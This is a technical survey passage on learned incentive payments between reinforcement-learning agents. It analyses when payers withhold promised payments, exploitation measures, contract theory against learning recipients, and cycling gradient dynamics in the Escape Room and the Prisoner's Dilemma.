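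The same formula covers the Prisoner's Dilemma if b is measured relative to −2, the payoff after cooperation has ended. Suppose each agent pays the other 1.5 for cooperating, and both cooperate and get −1. An agent that withholds its payment while the other still cooperates and pays gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so b is 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5. If only one agent pays, and it defects while the other cooperates, it gets 0 by withholding, so b is 2.

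| Arrangement | p | b | Smallest d if the recipient reacts immediately | Longest lag at which paying is worthwhile, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, payment of 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 219 episodes |
| Escape Room, payment of 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 160 episodes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both pay | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 50 episodes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one pays | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 28 episodes |

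A payer is more tempted to stop when it hands over more of its benefit, so a designer who wants to divide the gains fairly faces a trade-off. In the Escape Room, an even split would require a payment of 5.5, leaving each agent with 4.5, but it would raise the smallest acceptable d from 0.2 to 0.55.

The condition considers only payers that stop completely, so in one respect it understates the incentive to withhold payment. A policy-gradient recipient responds to its average reward. If the payer gives 2 for a random half of the lever pulls, the average payment is 1, which just covers the recipient's cost, and the recipient's updates push it neither towards the lever nor away from it. By paying slightly more than half the time, the payer can keep the recipient at the lever and save almost half of what it promised.

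### Payers that count only one episode

Many payers fail the test regardless of the lag, because standard reinforcement learning trains them to count only the current episode's rewards. Their d is therefore effectively 0, and no positive payment satisfies d ≥ p/b.

A payer can learn to withhold payment without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose it pays by choosing an action, at its own expense, and the recipient now pulls the lever out of habit. The payer gets 8 in episodes where it happens to pay and 10 in episodes where it doesn't, so its updates favour not paying. When the recipient eventually stops pulling the lever, the payer's returns collapse, but its updates don't connect the collapse with payments it skipped hundreds of episodes earlier.

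### Recipients left working without pay

The fullest study of this problem is Chelărescu's (2021) University of Edinburgh master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It argues that a payer can lead a recipient into a policy that benefits both, then stop paying once that policy has converged. Because payments are costly, learning pushes the payer to pay as little as it can without changing the recipient's behaviour.

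Chelărescu measures the harm by comparing two training runs. In one, the agents learn independently, without payments. In the other, they can pay each other. Agent i's exploitation in episode t is

eᵢ(t) = max(0, Gᵢ(t, independent) − Gᵢ(t, with payments))

where G is its return, including payments in the second case. The measure is positive when the agent would have done better in a world without payments.

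This measure works poorly in the original Escape Room. The reward of 10 is so attractive that independent agents both go to the closed door and lose 1 each. A recipient that pulls the lever without being paid also loses 1, so the measure is zero. Chelărescu therefore cut the door reward to 1.1. Independent agents then learned to stay put and got 0, which gave a sensible baseline.

In this modified game, two agents trained with Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, cooperated. One collected the whole door reward. The other kept pulling the lever even though it was no longer paid, and ended with a reward below 0.

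In this version, the payment must exceed 1 to cover the recipient's cost and stay below 1.1 to leave the payer a gain, so p/b is always above 0.9. By the lag condition, a lag of ten episodes then makes withholding profitable even with d = 0.99. The result is good evidence that the breach occurs, but the payer has a much stronger incentive to withhold in this game than in the original. The thesis also doesn't report how many seeds its curves are based on.

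Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that the problem isn't confined to Chelărescu's version. In their asymmetric Escape Room, where only one agent can use the door and the reward is still 10, they paired an LIO payer with an ordinary policy-gradient recipient. The recipient's average reward ended up between −1 and 0, so it received some payments, but not enough to cover the penalty for pulling the lever. It would have got 0 by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that early payments bias the recipient towards the lever and its exploration then declines, so it may not go back to staying put even when the payments no longer cover its penalty.

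### Letting recipients refuse rewards

Chelărescu tried to protect recipients by giving them an extra action that rejects incoming rewards. A rejected payment was still deducted from the payer's reward, which was meant to teach the payer to offer enough. The change prevented exploitation in the modified Escape Room, but it also ended cooperation. The agents never settled on a fair payment, and both finished at the start position with a return of 0.

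This is to be expected, because a recipient can refuse a payment only when one arrives, so it can't respond to a payer that has stopped paying by refusing. Refusal can only prevent the recipient from learning to cooperate in the first place. A rejected payment also teaches the payer that paying costs something and achieves nothing. The recipient's real power over the payer is that it can stop pulling the lever, and the option to refuse payments doesn't make it stop any sooner.

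Chelărescu's experiment in Cleanup had the opposite result. One LIO agent cleaned and the other harvested, but the cleaner got about +100 while the harvester that paid it ended at about −60. Independent agents got about +5 each. When the harvester tried to reduce its payments, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

Apples only add reward, so the harvester's loss must have come from the payments. Chelărescu left LIO's default settings unchanged. They charge the payer heavily for its payments in the Escape Room and hardly at all in Cleanup, which probably explains much of the difference between the games. A builder who sees a payer keep its promises should therefore check whether training charges the payer for its payments. If the charge is negligible, the result is little evidence of what a payer would do if it bore the cost of its payments.

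### Buyers that stop offering

Schmid and colleagues only suspected that payers in their action market were holding back offers. Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid (2022) report in *Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system* that buyers in this kind of market learn to exploit a cooperative partner. The buyers suddenly stop making the costly offer, although they still want the action. The partner performs it anyway, expecting the usual reward, and gets nothing. Kölle and colleagues call these episodes breaches of trust and warn that they can cause agents to unlearn cooperation.

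The seller in the original market cannot see the current offer before it acts, so a buyer can exploit the seller for as long as the seller's learning lags. Kölle and colleagues changed this order in a system where agents share processor cores to run computing jobs. An agent with an urgent job makes an offer to the agent using a core. The agent using the core sees the offer before it decides whether to give up its place, so it has nothing to accept if the other agent offers nothing.

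This removes the lag that buyers were exploiting. It requires more communication, as Kölle and colleagues acknowledge, and the offer still needs to be binding once the seller has accepted it. In their system, the environment records each promised payment and settles it when a job on that core finishes. They say cooperation tends to be more stable than in the older market, but their experiments measure how quickly jobs finish and what prices emerge, so they don't show how often buyers broke trust before or after the change.

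### The best moment to stop paying

The payers in these accounts drifted into withholding payment. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a payer that wants to earn as much as possible and knows that the recipient is a learner. In a broad class of games, this payer does best by paying for a while and then paying nothing.

A contract here is the payment rule in force in a given round. It binds the payer only for that round, so the payer can replace it in any later one. A linear contract gives the recipient a fixed fraction α of the reward its work produces. Under a free-fall contract, the payer offers one linear contract for the first part of the game and pays nothing for the rest.

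The recipient is a mean-based learner. In each round, it compares the total rewards that each action would have brought so far. If an action's total trails the best one by more than δT, where T is the number of rounds, the learner plays that action with probability at most δ, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Several common algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that have done well.

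Guruganesh and colleagues give an example with three actions. A success is worth 1 to the payer.

| Action | Cost to the recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the payer keeps the same rule throughout, it can pay 1/3 per success, which is just enough to get action 2, or 2/3, just enough for action 3. Either way it keeps 1/3 per round on average, and no fixed rule does better.

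Now suppose the payer pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game. The recipient plays action 3 and gains 1/6 per round, while the payer keeps 1/3. At the halfway point, the totals for actions 2 and 3 are both about T/12, and the total for action 1 is 0. The payer then stops paying. Action 3's total falls by 1/2 per round and action 2's by only 1/6, so the recipient switches to action 2. It keeps playing action 2 without payment until that action's total reaches 0, just as the game ends.

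The payer gets 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 per round in the second. Its average of 5/12 is a quarter more than it could get from any fixed rule. The recipient works unpaid for half the game and ends with about 0. Chelărescu's measure would show no exploitation here, since the recipient would also have got 0 without payments. A builder who wants to detect broken promises therefore has to compare payments with the earlier record as well as with the no-payment baseline.

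The lag in this example lasts half the game because the payer was generous at first. A mean-based learner counts past payments in favour of the action, so it can keep taking the action for some time after the payer stops paying.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that for any sequence of linear contracts there is a free-fall contract that earns the payer at least as much. Their proof simplifies an arbitrary sequence in steps:

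1. The learner responds to the average contract so far. While it keeps playing the same action, the payer can replace varying payments with their average and lose nothing.
2. When the learner is indifferent between two actions, a tiny extra payment tips it towards the more productive one. The payer keeps part of every success, so it gains.
3. After these changes, the learner's actions only ever step down from more productive to less productive.
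4. Any payment made during the descent would have done more good earlier, when it could have kept the learner on a better action for longer. So the payer should make all its payments first.

The theorem assumes that the recipient is mean-based, the game is long, and the payer knows when it will end and uses linear contracts. The last condition is no restriction if the only outcomes are success and failure. Guruganesh and colleagues extend the result to payers that scale a more complicated payment schedule up and down as a whole, but it can fail if the payer can vary the payments in other ways. They found a game with four actions and four outcomes in which the best free-fall contract earns the payer at most 0.753 per round and a more elaborate sequence earns at least 0.764. So the most profitable way to exploit a learner is not always to stop paying abruptly.

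In some games, including the Escape Room, the best free-fall contract has no unpaid phase. A mean-based recipient that gets 2 per episode for half the game builds up a credit of T/2, then loses 1 per unpaid episode and stops only at the end of the game. The payer has then paid T in total, almost the same as if it had offered slightly more than 1 throughout, and it averages about 9 either way. Stopping payment halfway saves money compared with paying the promised 2 throughout, but the payer does no better than if it had promised less and kept its word. The recipients studied by Chelărescu and by Yang and colleagues fared worse, because their habits persisted after the payments no longer covered their costs.

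### When both sides gain from a broken promise

An unpaid final phase can leave the recipient better off than the best fixed contract would. Guruganesh and colleagues construct games with n actions in which the payer's best dynamic contract raises the two sides' combined reward by a factor proportional to n, and the recipient's reward by a factor that grows with log n. The effect persists under small changes to the payoffs.

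In these games the more productive actions create much more value, but they require such large payments that the payer earns no more from them than from the unproductive ones. Under a fixed contract, the payer offers low pay and gets very little work. If it can recover its money later by withholding payment, it will pay a lot at the start for the most productive action. The recipient earns well in that phase and loses only part of its gains in the unpaid phase. Forcing the payer to keep one payment throughout would therefore leave the recipient poorer, even though it would protect the recipient from withholding.

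This is a reason to check both agents' total returns before treating a fall in payment as damage, but it doesn't justify withholding in general. In the three-action example, the payer's whole gain comes at the recipient's expense, and Guruganesh and colleagues say the recipient is worse off in many games.

### Recipients that react faster

The payer gains by withholding because the recipient is slow to react, so a quicker recipient can make withholding unprofitable. Two standards from learning theory make this precise. A no-regret learner does almost as well, on average, as if it had played the best single action throughout the game. A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard, under which it could not have gained much by replacing any one of its actions with another in every round where it played that action.

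The recipient in the three-action example meets the first standard but not the second. It ends with about 0, and no single action played in every round would have given it more. But in the rounds when it played action 2 without pay, it would have saved T/12 by playing action 1 instead.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that whether the payer gains by withholding depends on how the recipient learns. The payer in their model cannot commit to a payment rule, but it may know the recipient's algorithm and change its own behaviour over time. Let U* be the most the payer could earn per round if it could commit to a rule and the recipient always gave its best response. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the payer's average is at most U* plus an amount proportional to the learner's swap regret per round, which shrinks towards zero as the game goes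 on. The payer can get nearly U* by keeping to one rule, so in a long game it has almost nothing to gain by paying and later withholding. Against mean-based learners, a payer can sometimes do significantly better than U*.

Lin and Chen's result assumes that the recipient has no private information, and they cite auctions and other games in which a payer can exploit even a no-swap-regret learner that has some. A no-swap-regret recipient would also lose the benefit of generous early payments in the games where both sides gain. Training neural-network policies by policy gradient doesn't guarantee low swap regret, so a builder would have to measure the policies' lag directly.

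Continued exploration is a more practical way to keep a recipient responsive. Yang and colleagues found in the Escape Room that payers can maintain correct payments if recipients keep a high enough minimum rate of random exploration, because the recipients might still stop cooperating. This doesn't guarantee payment either, since Chelărescu's payer stopped paying under LIO's default settings. A builder can also put many encounters into one training episode and let the recipient observe recent payments. If the recipient learns to stop cooperating within the episode when payments stop, even a payer that considers only the current episode loses by withholding.

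If the recipient stops cooperating after a single missed payment, one random action by an exploring payer can end the arrangement. The recipient therefore needs to tolerate some missed payments, up to the limit given by the lag condition.

### Payers that don't know when the game ends

The payer's gain from the free-fall contract depends on when the game ends. In the three-action example, the recipient's credit runs out exactly when the game is due to end. If the game continues and the payer still pays nothing, the recipient moves to action 1 and the payer earns nothing more. Once the game has lasted a quarter longer than planned, the payer's average payoff has fallen to 1/3, the same as under the best fixed contract, and if the game goes on any longer the payer does worse than under that contract.

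Guruganesh and colleagues prove that uncertainty about when the game will end always erodes the payer's advantage over the best fixed contract. Suppose the payer knows only that the game will last between T and cT rounds. For any percentage, however small, if c is large enough, the payer cannot be ahead of the best fixed contract by that percentage at every possible end. The proof treats the recipient's accumulated credit as a finite resource that the payer must keep using up to stay ahead.

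However, a payer that could profit from a dynamic contract with a known end can still guarantee itself some smaller gain for any fixed c. Hiding the end of training or deployment from the payer is therefore an easy precaution that reduces the incentive to withhold but doesn't eliminate it.

### Payers that model the recipient's learning

A payer that can predict the recipient's updates accounts for the harm from withholding only as far ahead as it looks. For example, suppose an Escape Room recipient's policy is a single probability of pulling the lever, and its learning rate is 0.001. Skipping one payment of 2 lowers that probability by 0.002 relative to paying. Since the payer would otherwise net 8 per pull, its expected reward in the next episode falls by about 0.016. A payer that considers only one update compares that loss with the 2 it saves, so withholding looks worthwhile. LIO's payers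 look ahead by only one update, which may be why they sometimes skip payments.

Modelling the recipient can also lead the payer to pay less without stopping payment altogether. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) study a payer that sees the recipient's actions but not its rewards. One of their examples is an electricity company that pays another firm to use its stored power. The payer estimates the recipient's rewards from past offers and choices, and looks for the smallest payment that will get the recipient to take the action the payer wants. The estimate is harder to make because the recipient is also still learning, so some of its choices are experiments or mistakes.

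In the Escape Room, a payer of this kind might cut its payment from 2 to 1.1. The recipient would still gain by pulling the lever, and the lag condition implies that the payer would have less reason to stop paying altogether. But the recipient's gain would fall from 1 to 0.1, so a small error in the payer's estimate could push the payment below the recipient's cost.

A payer that looked further ahead, modelling the next few hundred updates, would see that withholding the payment ends cooperation and could decide to keep paying. But if it also knew when the game would end, it could use the same model to work out the most profitable moment to stop.

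## Working out whether payments and cooperation will settle

A payer that would gain by keeping its promise may still not learn to keep it, because its payments and the recipient's behaviour change together during training. Learning to pay keeps changing the game's equilibria while the policies are still adapting to the old ones, which Yang and colleagues list as an open question. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-analysed case, whether payments and cooperation settle depends on whether the payer bears the cost of its payments.

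### Unpaid incentives lead to cooperation

The analysis describes each agent by three numbers: its probability of cooperating, the amount it pays if the other agent cooperates, and the amount it pays if the other agent defects. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and each update follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from sampled play.

Let x be the recipient's probability of cooperating, p the payment for cooperation and q the payment for defection. The learning rates are α for cooperation and β for payments. (This α is unrelated to the weight that LIO puts on the cost of paying.) Each agent values its current situation as if the same round were repeated forever, so its return is its reward per round divided by 1 − γ. The discount factor therefore acts only as a multiplier on the learning rates. It is convenient to write

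k = α/(1 − γ)

because k is the amount by which one extra unit of payment raises the recipient's probability of cooperating in a single update.

With the standard rewards (−1, 0, −3 and −2), the updates for two LIO agents are

change in x = k(p − q − 1)

change in p = 2kβ/(1 − γ)

and q changes by the same amount as p in the opposite direction. The payer's gain of 2 from the recipient's cooperation therefore keeps pushing p up, whatever x and p are. Once p − q exceeds 1, cooperation rises too, until it is certain. This is the proof of Yang and colleagues' Proposition 1, that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game.

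Suppose γ = 0.99, α = 0.002 and β = 0.0001, and the recipient starts with x = 0, p = 1 and q = 0. If q cannot go below zero, p rises by 0.004 per update and the recipient cooperates with certainty after 51 updates. The payment keeps rising until it reaches the designer's cap.

Yang and colleagues also tested the result with neural networks and sampled gradients, in 20 runs of 60,000 five-round episodes. The pair's total reward per round came close to −2, the value for mutual cooperation. When they paired an LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient agent, the ordinary agent learned to cooperate and the LIO agent defected, for a total near −3. The LIO agent had no reason to cooperate because the ordinary agent could not pay it. The proposition therefore requires that both agents can pay, as well as that payments cost nothing.

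### What changes when the payer bears the cost

Sun and colleagues deduct each payment from the payer's reward and allow any payoffs that satisfy the Prisoner's Dilemma inequalities. Let y be the payer's own probability of cooperating. Their updates, slightly rearranged, are

change in x = k[y(R − T) + (1 − y)(S − P) + p − q]

change in p = (β/(1 − γ)) · {k[y(R − S) + (1 − y)(T − P)] − x}

change in q = (β/(1 − γ)) · {−k[y(R − S) + (1 − y)(T − P)] − (1 − x)}

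Each agent is both a payer and a recipient, so there are two copies of these equations. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, and payments between 0 and T − S, which is 3 with the standard rewards.

The first equation compares the recipient's payoff from cooperating with its payoff from defecting. The recipient's own payments to the other agent drop out because they depend on what the other agent does. In the second equation, the part in square brackets is what the payer gains from the recipient's cooperation. Multiplying this gain by k gives the payer's benefit, after a single update, from one more unit of payment. The x that follows is the cost of that unit, since the payer hands it over only when the recipient cooperates.

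Paying for defection makes defection more likely and also costs something whenever the recipient defects, so both parts of the third equation are negative. Sun and colleagues' Lemma 1 states that q reaches zero after at most

(T − S)(1 − γ)² / (αβ · min{T − P, R − S})

updates, rounded up, whatever its starting value. With the learning rates used above, that is 750 updates. From then on, only the payment for cooperation matters.

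### When full cooperation lasts

Sun and colleagues' main theorem covers two agents that start with the same probabilities and payments. It guarantees sustained mutual cooperation if

(α/(1 − γ))(R − S) ≥ 1

and otherwise the probability of cooperation does not converge to 1.

The reason is clearest when both agents already cooperate with certainty. Raising the payment by one unit then costs the payer one unit per round. The benefit the payer takes into account is k(R − S), the value of the extra cooperation that one update would bring. If k(R − S) is at least 1, the payer's updates never lower the payment. If it is less than 1, they cut the payment in every round of full cooperation, until it no longer covers what the recipient gives up by cooperating. Cooperation then falls, which makes payments cheaper on average, and the payer's updates start raising them again.

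So the payer, whose gradient looks only one update ahead, cuts payments to a dependable partner and raises them for an undependable one.

With the standard rewards R − S is 2, so k must be at least 0.5. At γ = 0.99 this means α must be at least 0.005. Sun and colleagues ran the equations on either side of this threshold, starting from a cooperation probability of 0.5 and no payments:

| α | Cooperation | Payment for cooperation |
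|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Keeps oscillating | Keeps oscillating |
| 0.005 | Reaches 1 and stays there | Stays at 2.5 |
| 0.006 | Reaches 1 and stays there | Rises to the cap of 3 |

Setting β = 0.01 in the equations reproduces the payment of 2.5. With β still at 0.01 and α at 0.004, cooperation first reaches both 0 and 1, then swings between about 0.6 and 1 roughly every ten updates.

The threshold is high. At k = 0.5, a payment one unit above the recipient's cost would move the recipient from never cooperating to cooperating half the time in a single update. Training normally uses much smaller steps, so it will probably stay below the threshold.

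The threshold also depends on the units of reward. Tripling every reward leaves the dilemma unchanged but triples R − S, which lowers the required α from 0.005 to about 0.0017. Altmann and colleagues designed a scheme to remove another form of this sensitivity to scale, and they show that the scheme achieves mutual cooperation in the general Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A worked example below the threshold

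With α = 0.002, β = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, k is 0.2. Once payments for defection have reached zero, the equations for the standard rewards reduce to

change in cooperation = 0.2 × (payment − 1)

change in payment = 0.01 × (0.4 − cooperation)

The following values are calculated from Sun and colleagues' equations; they did not report them. Each update changes cooperation first, then uses the new cooperation value to change the payment, as in their algorithm.

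| Update | Probability of cooperating | Payment for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 105 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 140 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At the start the recipient never cooperates, so a higher payment seems almost free and the payer's updates raise it. Cooperation starts to rise once the payment passes 1. When cooperation passes 0.4, the payer's updates start to cut the payment, but the payment is still above 1, so cooperation keeps rising to 0.8. The payment then drops below 1 and cooperation falls. By the time the payment has recovered to 1, the recipient has stopped cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

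A cycle lasts about 140 updates. For small learning rates and the standard rewards, the general formula is

period ≈ 2π(1 − γ)/√(αβ)

The payment stays within 9% of 1 while cooperation swings between 0 and 0.8, so a builder who monitored only the payment could easily miss the breakdown.

The probability of cooperating averages 0.4 over a full cycle. If two agents move through the cycle together, their payments cancel, and each gets −2 plus that probability. Their average reward is therefore −1.6 per round, compared with −1 for lasting cooperation and −2 for none.

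### The cost that the payment update leaves out

Sun and colleagues' payment update omits part of the cost of paying. A higher payment costs more each time the recipient cooperates, and it also makes the recipient cooperate more often, so the payer has to pay more often. Their derivation counts only the first effect. Differentiating the payer's reward in full adds −kp inside the curly brackets of the payment update when q is zero. In the example, it becomes

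change in payment = 0.01 × (0.2 × (2 − payment) − cooperation)

The consequences, again by calculation, are:

- The swings die away, though slowly. From the same start, cooperation first peaks at about 0.39, and the swings then halve in size roughly every 700 updates.
- Cooperation settles at 0.2, with a payment of 1. Each agent then gets −1.8, which is worse than its average in the permanent cycle.
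- Full cooperation becomes harder to sustain. The condition is now k(2R − T − S) ≥ 1, which doubles the threshold in this game to α = 0.01. At Sun and colleagues' own threshold of 0.005, cooperation would settle at 0.5.

The permanent oscillation therefore depends on the omission, but the failure to reach full cooperation does not. When one agent cooperates, the pair's total payoff rises by 2R − T − S if the other cooperates too, and the definition of the dilemma already requires this gain to be positive.

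The extra term also prevents the overpayment seen in the published runs. At α = 0.006, the payment in those runs rises to 3, although the recipient's cooperation is worth only 2 to the payer. Equal agents lose nothing by overpaying because their payments cancel, but an agent that paid without being paid would lose. With the full cost included, a payment that starts below 2 stays below 2.

### Why these updates go round in circles

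Apart from the omitted cost, the swings arise because the payments are a zero-sum part of the game, in which one agent receives exactly what the other pays. The expected payment per round is the payment multiplied by the probability of cooperating. The recipient's updates push this expected payment up, and the payer's push it down.

Gradient learning is known to circle in games of this form. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-player example in which one player's payoff is the product of the two players' numbers and the other's is minus that product. If both players follow their gradients continuously, play moves around the equilibrium at a constant distance. Cooperation and payment in the simplified equations follow the same pattern when measured from 0.4 and 1 respectively, except that the two change at different speeds.

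The order of the updates also matters. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) showed that in zero-sum games, strategies move away from the equilibrium if both agents update at once, but stay bounded and cycle if the agents take turns. In Sun and colleagues' algorithm the agents take turns, since the payment update uses the recipient's new probability of cooperating. If both updates used the old values, the swings in the worked example would grow by about 15% per cycle as long as they had room to grow. The probability of cooperating would peak at about 0.83 and then stay at 0 for part of each cycle.

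Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, observed alternating learners in rock-paper-scissors, where probabilities also have limits. The learners first run into the edge of the permitted range, which pushes them back, and then settle into a cycle that no longer touches it. The α = 0.004 run behaves similarly. Nan and colleagues prove that the average of all the strategies played so far approaches an equilibrium in such games, even while the current strategies keep cycling. This convergence does little for a recipient, which still goes through the unpaid stretches.

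Cycles are also common outside zero-sum games. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, trace the finding to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1964 that a natural learning rule can cycle forever in a game with three actions per player. They give an efficient test of whether a cycle is stable under two standard learning rules, and prove that a cycle stable under one is stable under the other. Changing the learning rule may therefore not stop the cycling. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning rule of a very general kind converges to the Nash equilibria.

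Payment schemes don't necessarily cycle. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) note that convergence guarantees usually need strong assumptions, which first-price auctions do not meet, yet gradient learners in those auctions end up close to the equilibrium. They explain part of this by showing that gradient learning can reach a smaller set of outcomes than the usual theory allows. Whether a payment scheme settles depends on the particular game and updates, so a builder has to calculate or test it.

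### Sampled gradients

Real agents estimate their gradients from a limited number of episodes, which adds random errors to every update. In Lotidis and colleagues' circling example, this noise makes the average squared distance from equilibrium grow without limit. In a second example, where each player's own payoff pulls it back towards the equilibrium, play stays nearby but keeps fluctuating. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) finds that random shocks disrupt regular cycles and push play towards the edge of the permitted range on average. If the same happens with payments, the swings will tend to grow until cooperation stops completely for periods.

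The full cost term pulls payments and cooperation only weakly towards a steady state. Suppose that sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each update of cooperation in the worked example. A rough calculation, ignoring the limit at 0, gives lasting swings with a standard deviation of about 0.16 around the settled value of 0.2. A run can therefore keep oscillating even when it would settle under the exact equations.

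### Unequal agents

Sun and colleagues prove their theorem only for identical starts, and acknowledge that unequal ones may give different results. With the standard rewards, unequal starts matter little because R + P − T − S is zero, so the payer's own cooperation no longer appears in the updates. One agent's payment and the other's cooperation form a closed pair, and each pair follows its own cycle. Agents that start differently may simply be at different points in the cycle, with one cooperating most of the time while the other hardly cooperates.

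If R + P − T − S is not zero, the two cycles affect each other. Setting S = −2.5 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged makes this expression −0.5. Each agent then has less reason to cooperate when the other cooperates more. If the agents are identical, their cooperation rises together, so both become less willing to cooperate and the swings shrink. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.007 and β = 0.001, the equations settle at a cooperation probability of about 0.14 and a payment of about 0.57.

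The same effect widens the gap between unequal agents, because the more one cooperates, the less the other does. By calculation, a small difference between the agents oscillates and grows by about 1.7% per update until a limit stops it. Sun and colleagues report a run with these settings in which cooperation became constant after about 300 updates. Their equations give this result if both agents start by paying 0.5, but not if they start with the unequal payments listed, 0.5 and 0. A positive R + P − T − S has the opposite effect, damping differences between the agents and amplifying the swings they share.

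A simulation with two identical agents can therefore miss an instability that appears as soon as they differ. Repeating the calculation from several unequal starts is worthwhile and takes only a few lines of code.

### Larger games

The theorem covers two agents and a single repeated choice, and there is no comparable theorem for more agents or for games with changing states. With more agents, a payer has to weigh payments to several recipients against each other, and may benefit from cooperation that another agent has paid for. In a game with changing states, such as Cleanup, the value of one act of cooperation depends on when and where it happens, and a neural network that adjusts its payment in one state may also change it in others.

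The agents in the equations also have no memory, so they cannot refuse to cooperate in one round because a payment failed to arrive in the round before. They respond only through the slow change in x, which is another form of the learning lag in the earlier conditions. The neural-network agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment on this game did observe the previous round's actions, so the proof does not cover even that experiment.

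### Looking further ahead

An obvious remedy is to change the payments more slowly than the policies. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) gives conditions under which incentives and strategies converge when the incentives change much more slowly than the strategies. The paper treats the two processes separately and does not try to show that the strategies settle while the incentives stay fixed. Its conditions also require step sizes that shrink over time. Lotidis and colleagues point out that shrinking step sizes can make learning very slow, which is why constant ones are more common in practice.

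Lowering β alone does not stop the cycling in Sun and colleagues' equations. Dividing it by 100 in the worked example lengthens the cycle from about 140 updates to about 1,400, but cooperation still swings around 0.4 because the payer still judges each payment by the recipient's next update.

Looking further ahead, which Yang and colleagues left for future work, would help. Suppose the payer holds its payment fixed for n of the recipient's updates, differentiates through all of them, and judges the payment by its reward at the end. One more unit of payment then raises cooperation by nk instead of k. With the full cost included, the condition for lasting cooperation in the standard game becomes nk ≥ 1, so the payer in the example would need to look five updates ahead, or 100 at a more typical k of 0.01.

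Kolumbus and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the payment rules fixed. They mention adding a second layer of learning, over the rules themselves, but do not analyse it.

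## Reading training runs for broken promises

In exact equations, a builder can see payments and cooperation cycle, each driving changes in the other. This is harder to see in a real training run, where the usual record is a curve of total reward averaged over seeds. The curve may wobble, rise and then fall, or never rise. A payer that withholds payments can cause any of these patterns, but so can noise, exploration or badly scaled rewards.

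### How an unreliable payer unsettles the recipient

Many agents learn by keeping an estimate of what each action is worth and moving it a little towards each new reward. Take an Escape Room recipient that has been getting 2 for each pull of the lever. After the penalty of 1, its estimate for pulling is about 1. If the payer then stops, each pull brings −1, and after n unpaid pulls the estimate is

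−1 + 2(1 − a)ⁿ

where a is the size of the update. The estimate stays above 0, the value of staying put, for the first 6 unpaid pulls if a = 0.1 and for the first 68 if a = 0.01. Until then, the recipient acts on an estimate that describes the payer's old behaviour.

Agents that learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent episodes sampled at random, react even later. If the buffer starts with 5,000 paid episodes of one pull each, the average stored reward for pulling falls to 0 only after unpaid episodes have replaced 2,500 of them.

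A payer that pays only some of the time also makes the recipient's updates noisier. If it pays 2 with probability q, a pull earns the recipient 2q − 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(q(1 − q)), which is zero when the payer always pays. At q = 0.55, the average is only 0.1 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the recipient would need about 400 pulls before the average stood two standard errors above zero. Until then, whether the recipient drifts towards the lever or away from it depends largely on chance.

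Chance matters even more early in training, when the recipient has to learn to cooperate before the payer learns to stop paying. Suppose the payer's probability of paying starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.001 per episode. Pulling the lever is worthwhile on average only while that probability is above 0.5, which gives the recipient 300 episodes to learn. If it has a one-in-ten chance of pulling the lever in each episode, it pulls about 30 times on average, but in roughly one seed in twenty it pulls fewer than 20 or more than 40 times. Each rewarded pull makes the next one more likely, so these early differences grow. Identical agents can therefore end up cooperating in one seed and doing nothing in another.

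### Seeds in which cooperation never starts

Yang and colleagues ran 20 seeds of each method in the Escape Room. LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward, which is 9 with two players and 8 in a three-player version where two agents have to pull the lever. Agents with a give-reward action succeeded in only some seeds.

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an opponent-shaping method, did too. When an opponent-shaping agent learns, it takes the other agent's next update into account, so it can use its own actions to steer what the other agent learns. LIO steers only through its payments, while a LOLA agent steers through its whole policy, to which Yang and colleagues added the give-reward action.

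In the asymmetric version, a LOLA payer and an ordinary policy-gradient recipient cooperated in only 2 of 20 seeds. An average would misrepresent these runs. If the two successes each earned 9 and the eighteen failures each earned −5 (the payer's penalty for five steps without an open door), the mean would be −3.6, a value that no seed produced.

A spread like this is weak evidence of withholding, because a payer can break a promise only after the recipient has learned to expect the payment. In the failed seeds, the payer probably never learned to pay. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the delayed credit for payments.

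The spread can also widen when the game and the cost of paying stay the same and only the payer's method of estimating the effect of its payments changes. Yang and colleagues tested a version of LIO that estimates this effect from the episode in which the payments are made, without waiting for a second one. It corrects for the recipient's update by giving more weight to events that the updated policy would have made more likely. In the asymmetric Escape Room, this version's results varied more, and the payer earned less and paid more than it needed to. Erratic payments in a training run may therefore come from the payer's estimate as well as its incentives.

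Exploration may contribute too. Yang and colleagues tuned each method separately, and in the three-player game LIO had a minimum exploration rate of 0.3, compared with 0.05 for agents that gave a fixed reward. This is fair, but it means the methods differ in more than how agents reward each other.

### A lapse in Cleanup

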